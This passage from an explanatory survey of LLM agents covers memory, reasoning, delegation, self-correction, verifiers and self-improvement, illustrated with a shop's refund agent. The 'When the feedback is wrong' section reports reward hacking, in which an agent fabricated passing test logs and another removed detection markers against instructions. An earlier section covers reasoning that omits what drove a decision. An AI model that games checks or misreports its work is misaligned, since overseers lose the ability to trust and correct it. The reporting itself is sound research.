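Wang and colleagues got much better results by keeping constraints out of the summary. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any constraints into a separate record, which the harness attaches to each summary. The record captured 90–95% of the constraints. In tests with two possible answers, the share of replies that obeyed the constraint rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to 93–96%. For the manager's 60 claims, the shop could more simply switch off the refund tool until she approves the list.

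### Memory that outlasts a run

Developers often borrow four terms from psychology to describe what an agent remembers.

| Kind of memory | What it holds | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The current context | The customer's message and the record of order 4417 |
| Episodic | Particular past events | In March, the shop promised this customer free return postage |
| Factual | Facts detached from any one event | Halden Home accepts returns within 14 days |
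| Procedural | Ways of doing things | After a refund, look up the order again |

Working memory disappears when the run ends, unless the harness saves it. The other three can last for months in files or a database. Procedural memory is one way an agent can improve with experience.

Writing to long-term memory typically takes three steps. After a conversation, a model picks out what is worth keeping. It then compares each item with existing entries and decides whether to add it, replace an older entry or discard it. Finally, the harness stores the text with a date, the customer's account number and an embedding. Each step can introduce errors. The selection can lose a detail, as a summary can. If the model adds a customer's new address without replacing the old one, later searches may return both.

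The basic way for an agent to read its memory is to run a fixed retrieval pipeline over memory entries instead of document chunks. Jiang, Li and Li (2026), in *MemRetriever*, point out that no fixed number of entries suits every question. "What did you promise me in March?" may need one entry, while "How often have I complained about packaging?" may need ten from different conversations.

Their system trains a separate search model to collect evidence in a loop. At each step, the model can send several queries at once, send one precise query to fill a gap, or filter what it has found and assess whether it is enough. Training rewards each search for the new evidence it adds. If the packaging question needs three conversations, a search earns credit for finding the first of them, but a later search earns none for finding it again. This avoids the weakness of a single score for the whole attempt,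 but someone must first label the entries each question needs. Jiang and colleagues, who work for a company that develops memory software, report that their 4-billion-parameter model retrieved evidence better than DeepSeek-v4-Flash on LongMemEval. Sen and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare grep with vector search.

A low score on a memory test may reflect poor searching rather than poor storage. In Sen and colleagues' comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored from 33% to 84% on the same stored conversations.

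These tests also treat the stored history as true. A customer may say the shop promised her free postage when it didn't. If the agent stores "promised free postage", a later run will retrieve this as a fact and may pay for her postage. An entry that reads "customer says the shop promised free postage, no record found" takes a few more tokens, but the next run can check the claim.

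## Reasoning and planning between actions

Most current models write some reasoning, the $z_t$ of the loop equations, after reading an observation and before writing the next tool call. This text matters because the model reads it before writing the action. It doesn't change the shop's database, and the customer normally never receives it.

### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a format in which the agent repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation. Many agents still work in a similar way. In the cracked-kettle run, a thought before the order lookup might be "The policy covers damage within 30 days, so I need the delivery date". The agent can also use thoughts to split a task into parts or change its plan after an error.

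Most of the tests used PaLM-540B, a Google model not trained in this format, with a few worked examples in its context. Deleting the thoughts from the examples gave an agent that only acted, while deleting the actions and observations gave a model that only reasoned from what it had learned in training.

| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 29.4% | 25.7% | 27.4% |
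| FEVER (checking claims) | 56.3% | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | – | 45% | 71% |
| WebShop (finding and buying a product) | – | 30.1% | 40.0% |

The ALFWorld scores are for the best of six prompts, and ReAct averaged 57% over all six. Thoughts added only about two points on the question sets but much more on the longer tasks, where the agent without them failed to break down its goal or lost track of the game's state.

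Reasoning alone beat ReAct on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues read 200 of the runs and found that invented facts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that ReAct's gains came from alternating thoughts and actions. It attributes the gains on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks. It also found that ReAct was sensitive to trivial changes in the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms.

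### When models learn to reason

That dispute matters less for current models, which usually need no worked examples. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how training puts successful patterns of reasoning into the weights, as it does with tool calls. Many models can now reason, call a tool, and continue reasoning with the result before they answer. This reasoning makes up much of their output. In a customer-service test in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026), it accounted for more than four-fifths of Gemini 3 Flash's output tokens.

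*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) measured the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same model. The agent had to archive log files without touching any locked ones. A background program kept locking and unlocking files and announced which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history in its context. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% with reasoning. In a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%.

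A row of dots of the same length did not help, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Fresh reasoning mattered more than old reasoning. In runs of eight steps, deleting earlier reasoning made little difference if the model reasoned again at each step, but in runs of sixteen steps, keeping the earlier reasoning cut violations from 4.6% to 1.7%. Old notes can mislead an agent that doesn't reason afresh. When a note described a file as unlocked but the file had since been locked, Qwen3-8B without reasoning moved it in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the notes were absent.

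More reasoning can also make tool use worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes three such errors, which the refund agent could also make. It might work out a partial refund in its reasoning instead of using a calculator, and get it wrong. It might assume a seven-day limit and search only for pages that confirm it. Or it might conclude, without trying, that it can't open an archived order.

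### Reacting, planning and searching

Agents also differ in how far ahead they reason. Suppose a customer's kettle arrives cracked and she needs a working one by Friday. The warehouse has none left, but a branch can deliver one on Thursday for £6. The exchange tool rejects any order that already has a refund. The agent has none of this information at the start.

An agent that reacts chooses one action at a time. It might find that a customer qualifies for a refund, pay her £42, and only then learn that the exchange tool rejects her order. Reacting works well if the agent tries the exchange first, because it can then check the branches if the item is out of stock.

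An agent that plans first writes out all its steps before acting, such as "check the warehouse, order the exchange, refund her if that fails". This plan puts the refund last, and a manager can approve it before anything happens. But the plan only includes checking the warehouse for kettles, so an agent that follows it rigidly will refund her even though the branch could help. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a compromise in which a lead agent saves a plan outside its context window and can revise its strategy as results come in.

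An agent can also draft several plans and search for the best one. In methods such as Tree of Thoughts, a scoring function $\hat v$ rates each partial plan, and the agent looks for the plan $\tau$ with the highest total:

$$\tau^*\in\arg\max_{\tau}\sum_t \hat v(u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the point a plan has reached after step $t$. Liu and colleagues describe ReAct as greedy by comparison, because it follows one line of thoughts and actions. Suppose the totals are 9 for an exchange from the warehouse, 7 for one from the branch and 4 for a refund. When the stock lookup comes back empty, the warehouse plan's total falls to 0 and the agent chooses the branch. Search helps when several routes could work and the scores are accurate. It takes a lot of computation, since three options at each of four steps give 81 plans. The agent also can't undo a refund after trying it, so it has to rely on predictions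 for some plans.

If many customers make this request, a fixed workflow would probably work better than all three designs. Code would check the warehouse, then the branches, and then offer a refund. The model would only pick out the deadline from the message. The workflow couldn't issue a refund too early, but it would fail if a customer also wanted the kettle sent to her sister.

In the ReAct experiments, a workflow outperformed ReAct on HotpotQA. It generated 21 answers to each question by reasoning alone and chose the most common one, scoring 33.4%, six points more than ReAct. Trying ReAct first and using this vote only when ReAct had no answer after seven steps scored 35.1%.

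### Does the written reasoning cause the action?

Mouseli and Moayedi also tested whether the model acts on the reasoning it writes. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between them. With the reasoning it had written for the locked version, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, although the history in its context still listed the file as locked.

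However, when Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about the lock, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The action seems to depend more on the reasoning's conclusion and plan than on any single fact in it. Swapping the reasoning also did not always work. When the lock had changed during the run, the swap still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Both are small models from one developer, and the task is a toy problem.

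*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) also found that agents carry out the decisions they state. The errors came earlier, when the agents drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. The measured rate of mismatch between stated and actual decisions differed about tenfold depending on whether the researchers guessed the stated decision from the last matching phrase or had the agent tag it.

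A model's written reasoning can influence an action yet omit something else that influenced it. Researchers can test for omissions by putting a hint to the answer in the prompt and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. This figure may not apply to ordinary tool calls. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that faithfulness varies with where and how the model receives such cues.

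Evidence also suggests that some reasoning comes after the choice. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites 2025 work which found that an agent's plans and reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome. Mouseli and Moayedi cite a 2026 study in which researchers could sometimes read a model's answer from its internal activity before the model wrote any reasoning.

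Suppose the refund agent pays a claim that arrived two days late and writes, "The delay is minor and the photo shows clear damage." The customer had mentioned she was a journalist. If the agent paid because of that, its written reasoning doesn't show it, and someone reading the trajectory would conclude the agent was lenient about dates. The evidence-bank check by Kim and colleagues, which tests each thought against earlier observations, could pass this thought because the photo does show damage. A better test is to rerun the case several times with and without the word "journalist" and compare how often the agent pays.

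Someone looking for errors also needs to know which reasoning was in the model's context at each step. The default chat formats of both Qwen models delete earlier reasoning from the context at every turn. A log may therefore contain a thought from step 2 that was no longer in the context at step 6, when the agent made its mistake.

### Delegating to several agents

An agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, each of which runs its own loop in a separate context. If a single agent opens ten sellers' return pages of 5,000 tokens each, one per step, it rereads the earlier pages at every step and processes 275,000 input tokens in total. Ten subagents that read one page each process 50,000, plus their instructions and reports, and they can work at the same time. Of 53 cases in which delegation helped the model GLM-5.3-Flash, *MS-Eval* (2026) attributes 33 to keeping material out of the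 main context and 15 to parallel work.

In practice, delegation often uses more tokens. Anthropic reports that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. However, in Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. In one task, the subagents found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, which the single agent failed to do.

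The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing the work, because the multi-agent system could also use more tokens. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both designs the same budget of reasoning tokens on two sets of questions. Single agents matched or beat five multi-agent designs, except when the researchers sufficiently impaired the single agent's ability to use its context.

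*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared one single-agent and four multi-agent designs with similar limits on total steps. On financial analysis, where agents could research different sources in parallel, a central coordinator with subagents raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. On crafting tasks in Minecraft, every multi-agent design scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item, while the multi-agent system unnecessarily assigned separate agents to research the recipe and check the inventory. The researchers suggest as a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent gets about 45% of tasks right.

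Yang and Shi tested this rule on simulated airline, retail and telecom customers, so their study is the closest to the shop's situation. Their multi-agent system had a coordinator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on policy, all running the same model. Each pairing of model and domain had 50 tasks, run three times with each design. The multi-agent system could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. It still did worse in 12 of the 13 pairings that passed the technical checks and tied in the other, averaging 28 points lower in the main analysis. In the two pairings where the single agent scored clearly below 45%, delegation lowered the score by 13 and 22 points. Delegation also didn't measurably reduce wrong changes to the database.

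The coordinator in this system never received the tool schemas, which was a serious flaw. Of its 2,744 orders to change something, the database agent carried out only 25% exactly as written. Many of the others named tools that didn't exist or used the wrong arguments. Giving the coordinator the schemas raised the share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the main experiment. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about this design than about delegation in general.

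Newer models need less help from subagents. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build whole programs and scored the programs on hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 5 points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on some hard tasks. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests for a database tool, compared with 77% with subagents. An added instruction to study how the original program behaves before writing any code raised the single agent's score to 75%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added 2 points.

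How agents divide work may matter more than whether they divide it. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents build a server that runs a language model and are scored on the server's income per hour of computing. Requiring them to delegate at least five tasks to subagents raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from $7.31 to $10.32 but cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol's main agent followed a subagent's advice against a major rewrite, and much of the subagents' output never reached the finished server.

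Vague instructions cause other failures. In Anthropic's early system, the lead agent asked subagents to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the car industry's 2021 chip shortage, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Another early version started 50 subagents for a simple question.

The greater danger for the shop is that two agents act on the same order. If one subagent issues a refund while another sends a replacement, neither has the other's action in its context, and the customer may receive both. The shop could give only one agent the tools that make changes, as Yang and Shi did, but that agent then needs precise instructions and current records from all the others.

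## Feedback, self-correction and self-improvement

When the refund agent looks up order 4417 again after attempting the refund, the record it gets back is feedback, meaning information about the result of an action. If the record shows no refund, and the agent finds the fault and successfully refunds the £42, it has corrected itself by making a better attempt at the same task. That correction helps only with this refund, whereas self-improvement is a lasting change that helps with later tasks, such as a stored note that the refund tool takes amounts in pence.

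### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) turns failed attempts into written advice for the next attempt. An agent tries a task and an evaluator scores the result. A language model then reads the attempt and the score and writes a short account of what went wrong. The harness adds this account to the context and resets the task, and the agent tries again. The harness keeps only the last one to three accounts, and the model's weights don't change.

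In one household task from ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. After the failure, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1, and the second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. Without written accounts of its failures, the same agent stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The evaluator was a crude rule that flagged a run if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions.

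For programming, the agent wrote up to six tests and ran its code against them. This raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80.1% to 91.0%. On a similar set called MBPP, the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. The agent's tests were worse on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues also removed each part in turn, on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without written accounts left the score at 60%, adding both raised it to 68%, and adding written accounts without tests lowered it to 52%. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best. A simple explanation that fits them is that, without tests, the agent couldn't tell when its code was already right and went on to damage it.

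### The objection from 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains depended on access to the correct answers, which a working agent does not have. In Reflexion's tests on HotpotQA, for example, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and allowed another attempt only if the answer was wrong.

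In the experiment, models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again with the review in context, for up to two rounds. In one version, the harness stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model received no outside signal. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters.

| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | Without it |
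|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

A little algebra explains why a good model has so much to lose. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

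$$p'=p(1-d)+(1-p)\,c$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $c/d$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, $p/(1-p)$ is about 21. Even if the review fixed half of its wrong answers, spoiling more than 2.4% of the right ones would leave it worse off. An answer key sets $d$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall.

The answer key also lets the model rule out wrong options. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that learns its first choice was wrong can pick from the other four and, if that is also wrong, from the remaining three. Random guessing would fix half of the errors in two rounds. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is most of the increase to the 89.7% in the table.

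The harm was sometimes small. With the best of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo scored half a percentage point lower on each test, or one question in 200. The firmer finding is that none of the prompts improved scores. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to Reflexion's programming results, where the agent had no answer key. The agent wrote its own tests, but running the code gave it information that the model had not written.

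Huang and colleagues also compared debate between models with a simple vote, using nine responses for each. Having several copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independent answers raised it to 88.2%. Extra attempts improved accuracy, but having the models criticise each other had no advantage over a vote.

### What current models do

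Reasoning models now check their work in the text they write before answering, so asking one to review its answer adds to checking it has already done. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer a model reached in its reasoning with its final answer, and found that the checks in between mostly confirmed the first answer. Typically, fewer than 2% of these checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also checked their work more on easy problems than on hard ones.

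That figure probably understates how much checking helps. It leaves out errors the model catches before its first answer, and when most first answers are right, there is little left to fix. Still, a long passage of "let me double-check" is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates three abilities: detecting that there is an error, locating it, and correcting it. The weaker models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger DeepSeek. The proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper. If this holds generally, the inequality above is harder for better models to satisfy, because $p/(1-p)$ rises and $c$ falls.

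Other work is more favourable to self-correction. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tests common sense, maths and programming, and reports that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved consistently over repeated rounds, though by less in later rounds. Some of the methods it compares search the web, so not all of its results are for unaided correction. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself over several turns.

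On balance, this evidence still supports Huang and colleagues' main point, though not the claim in their title. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (October 2026) described a growing literature finding that self-correction is limited without external feedback. Current models can fix some of their errors unaided, but developers can't rely on them to do so.

### Verifiers

To correct an error, an agent needs better information than it had when it made the error. Suppose the refund agent refuses the cracked-kettle claim because it found last year's policy page, which allows only seven days for claims. If the harness prompts the model with "Are you sure?", the model rereads the same page and confirms the refusal. Checking a database that holds only current rules would catch the mistake.

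Even without a better model, a better signal can come from new information, as in that lookup, or from an independent attempt, as in the vote over nine answers. It can also come from the same model if checking an answer is easier than producing it, as when a sum is hard to set up but easy to test. This last case is the strongest reason to expect some unaided self-correction, and it explains why results differ so much between tasks.

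A verifier checks the agent's work without relying on the agent's opinion. The shop could use several, though each misses some errors.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service replies "accepted" | The request was valid | A payment that fails later |
| The order record shows a £42 refund | The shop recorded the payment | A refund that nobody owed |
| Code compares the dates with the seller's return period | The claim is in time | A false claim of damage |
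| A second model reads the case | The reasoning has no obvious hole | Errors that both models make |
| The customer writes back a week later | She is satisfied or isn't | Overpayments she doesn't mention |

A harness often lets the agent retry until its work passes the check. Let $p$ now be the chance that one attempt is right, $s$ the share of right attempts that pass, and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that pass. If attempts are independent, the share of accepted work that is right is

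$$q=\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

With $s=0.95$ and $f=0.10$, 93% of accepted decisions are right if the agent gets 60% of claims right. On harder claims, where it gets only 20% right, 70% of accepted decisions are right. More retries get more cases past the check, but the same fraction of them will be wrong because the formula doesn't depend on the number of retries. Only a stricter verifier or a better agent can raise $q$.

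Feedback that wrongly reports an error also does damage. In Shinn and colleagues' experiment, 59% of the MBPP programs that failed the agent's own tests were correct. When a program failed, the tests were more likely to be wrong than the code, but the agent was given the failure as evidence against its code.

### Notes, skills and prompts

An agent improves only if some part of it changes and stays changed. Liu and colleagues distinguish methods that work through the context from methods that update the weights. Notes, skills and prompts change what enters the context $c_t$ in the loop equations. A new harness can also change the update rule $U$, and training changes the weights $\theta$.

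Saving notes is the easiest way for an agent to improve itself. In Reflexion, the agent writes notes about its failures, but the experiments used them to retry the same task, so they tested self-correction rather than improvement on new tasks. A note like "find both objects before picking one up" might help in another room, but "the lamp is on desk 1" would not. Even when the agent retried the same 100 shopping requests in WebShop, it showed no sign of improvement after four rounds, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the test. They report that its notes were not helpful.

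An agent's explanation of its own error can also give the wrong cause. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* found that a model's explanation of its error may not match the accuracy and confidence it shows in separate sessions. If the payment service goes down one Friday, the refund agent might store "refunds fail on Fridays" and delay every Friday's refunds from then on.

A skill is a more structured form of note. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, define it by three parts: a main document of instructions, any supporting files or scripts, and the conditions under which the agent should use it. An early example is Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays Minecraft. It kept its successful runs and built executable skills from them, so that later tasks could reuse the code. A skill file for the shop might look like this:

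```text
Name: refund for damage on arrival
Use when: the customer reports damage and gives an order number
Steps: 1. Look up the order and note the seller.
       2. Run check_return_period.py with the delivery date.
       3. If the claim is in time, refund the item price in pence.
       4. Look up the order again before writing to the customer.
Attached: check_return_period.py
```

The harness can show the model only a skill file's name and conditions at first, then load the rest when the conditions match the task. People write many of these files, and others come from agents' past runs. The platform SkillsMP lists more than 700,000 skills and SkillNet lists more than 300,000, though many of them may be of little use.

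Whether a skill carries over to a new task depends heavily on its conditions. Zhou and colleagues warn that a poor match can retrieve an unsuitable procedure, and that a skill can break when something it relies on changes. If the agent wrote its refund skill after ten successful claims on the shop's own kettles, it might have written "within 30 days" into step 2. The skill would then approve a refund for a toaster returned to Halden Home after 20 days, six days past the deadline. A fair test would run the agent with and without the skill on claims that weren't used to write it.

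Prompts can change in a similar way. An optimiser, usually another language model, reads failed runs and proposes new instructions. The harness scores each version on a set of test cases and keeps the best. Better wording can raise scores considerably. On a writing test with set constraints, an earlier method had raised a model's score from 44.0 to 67.0 through repeated self-correction, using seven calls. Huang and colleagues instead stated the requirements clearly in the first instruction, and a single call scored 81.8. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. In Lyu and colleagues' coding test, one added instruction helped GPT-5.6 Sol almost as much as subagents did.

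Those two gains measure how much a good instruction helps, but an automatic search may not find one. An instruction that fits one task closely can also fail on the next. For example, "Study how the original program behaves" doesn't help when there is no original program.

### An agent that edits its own harness

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would change its own code only after proving the change beneficial. Because in practice nobody can prove this for most changes, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

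Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test runs and propose one new feature.
3. Have the parent write that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. Score the new agent on programming tasks, and archive it if it can still edit code.

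The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for most of the work, stays fixed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The improvements were mostly practical. The original editing tool could only overwrite a whole file, but a later version could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them.

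Two control experiments support the design. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. When each agent built only on the latest version, a bad change held back all later versions. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, so a rule that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have discarded them.

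Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the gains carried over.

| Test of the final agent | First agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Developed on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Developed on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Polyglot is a set of programming tasks in several languages, and most of the tasks are confined to one file. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 30.7% on it, and the agent developed on SWE-bench did nearly as well. On SWE-bench, however, the agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points, compared with 30 points for the agent developed on SWE-bench itself. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence of general skill, but the second looks more like specialisation.

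Choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a small test also inflates the winner's score, which is partly due to luck. The best agent improved from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during development, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller.

The method assumes that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing its own program. This should hold for coding agents, because editing the program is programming, but it holds for few others. There is no reason to expect a refund agent that handles claims well to be good at rewriting its harness, so the shop would need a separate coding agent for that.

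### Changing the weights

Training can make improvements part of the model. In self-training, a model writes many answers, rates them, and trains on the ones it rates highest. This can work only as long as the model judges answers better than it writes them. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the difference between the two abilities as the force that drives improvement. The result is an exponential curve with a ceiling. In simplified notation, accuracy after $n$ rounds is

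$$A_n=A_\infty-(A_\infty-A_0)\,e^{-kn}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A_\infty$ the ceiling and $k$ the speed. Suppose a model starts at 60%, its ceiling is 80%, and each round closes half of the remaining distance. It would reach 70%, 75% and 77.5% in the first three rounds and never pass 80%. The paper reports that experiments with several models and datasets followed this kind of curve. It also argues that a limited amount of outside data can raise the ceiling by making the model a better judge.

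Reinforcement learning that checks outputs against a known answer or a test suite avoids this limit, because the reward comes from outside the model. The gains can still be narrow. For example, Search-R1's improvement did not carry over to the harder questions of BrowseComp-Plus.

### When the feedback is wrong

Suppose the shop rewards its agent for every ticket it closes. A proper refund takes six tool calls, while replying "We have noted your complaint" and closing the ticket takes two. With 600 calls, the agent can close 100 tickets the first way or 300 the second. Training on that reward makes the second approach more likely, even if the agent has no intention to cheat. If the shop then subtracts reopened tickets, the agent can score well by telling unhappy customers to open a new ticket instead.

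In one of two cases from the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the agent created its own false feedback. When the context grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without calling any tool. In one such passage, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though none had run. Sakana AI, which worked on the project, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that these invented logs stayed in the context and the agent later took them as proof that its changes worked.

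Zhang and colleagues then had the system try to fix this fault. The harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call, and the agent lost points. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with real remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another scored 2 after only two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer identify imitated calls.

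A comment in the altered code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", so the edit could look like routine tidying. But the reason for the edit doesn't affect selection. The system favours high scores, and the agent that disabled the check outscored the one that had partly solved the problem. People found the change because the archive kept a record of every edit.

The agent couldn't see the detector's code in this experiment. Such cases happened more often when it could. Hiding a check therefore helps, but it wasn't enough here, because the agent could still edit the part of the harness that supplied the check's data. The shop has the same problem if its agent can change the order records that the shop uses to grade it.

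A score can also mislead when it hasn't been tampered with. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* gave models the same material as a forced choice and as an open question, and found that accuracy on the forced choice overstated their ability on the open question. A refund agent tuned on "approve or refuse?" would get half of the cases right by guessing if the two answers were equally common, and its score would not measure whether it can work out a partial refund.

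### How strong are these loops now?

The best evidence for strong self-improvement comes from programming, where tests are easy to run and fairly reliable. On SWE-bench, the Darwin Gödel Machine's final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, an agent that people had put a great deal of effort into. Later systems remove some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of how productive an agent's descendants are when choosing which line to develop, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the rules people had written for choosing parent agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a successor called Hyperagents can edit its own procedure for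 making changes and has improved in several domains.

However, a single Darwin Gödel Machine run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model calls, and the resulting agent was still behind the best commercial agents of the time. People also chose the benchmark and supplied the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better models may make some harness improvements unnecessary. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest this may be true of subagents, since GPT-6.1 Sol gained little from them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the original simple harness, and it gained 40 points from the evolved one.

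Outside programming, the main obstacle is likely to be the lack of a reliable verifier. The refund agent produces thousands of outcomes a month, but few of them clearly show what the right decision was. The shop could have staff carefully work out the right decision for a few hundred past claims and store the results where the agent can't read or edit them. It could then test each proposed note, skill or prompt on some of those claims and keep the rest for a final check on the version it chooses.

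## Reliability over many steps and many runs

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would get every step of a 100-step task right in only $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of its runs, assuming that every step has the same success rate, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one. Under the same assumptions, it would succeed at the cracked-kettle refund, which takes five tool calls, 95% of the time. The common argument that agents can't do long tasks because small errors compound depends on these assumptions.

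### Do errors compound?

At the same average success rate per step, fewer runs succeed when some steps are harder than others. Looking up an order by its number rarely fails, for example, while judging from a photo whether the courier broke the kettle may fail often. If 98 of 100 steps are certain to succeed and the other two each have a 50% chance, the average is 99%, but only 25% of runs succeed. Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. If the agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, the average is again 99%, but 57% of runs succeed.

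Errors also tend to cluster. A refund agent that reads last year's policy page will apply the wrong deadline in every later step that uses the deadline. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about 37 runs will have none. If they come in bursts of five within a run, at least 80 runs will have none. Clustering therefore makes long tasks look more feasible for a given error rate, though the runs that go wrong contain more errors.

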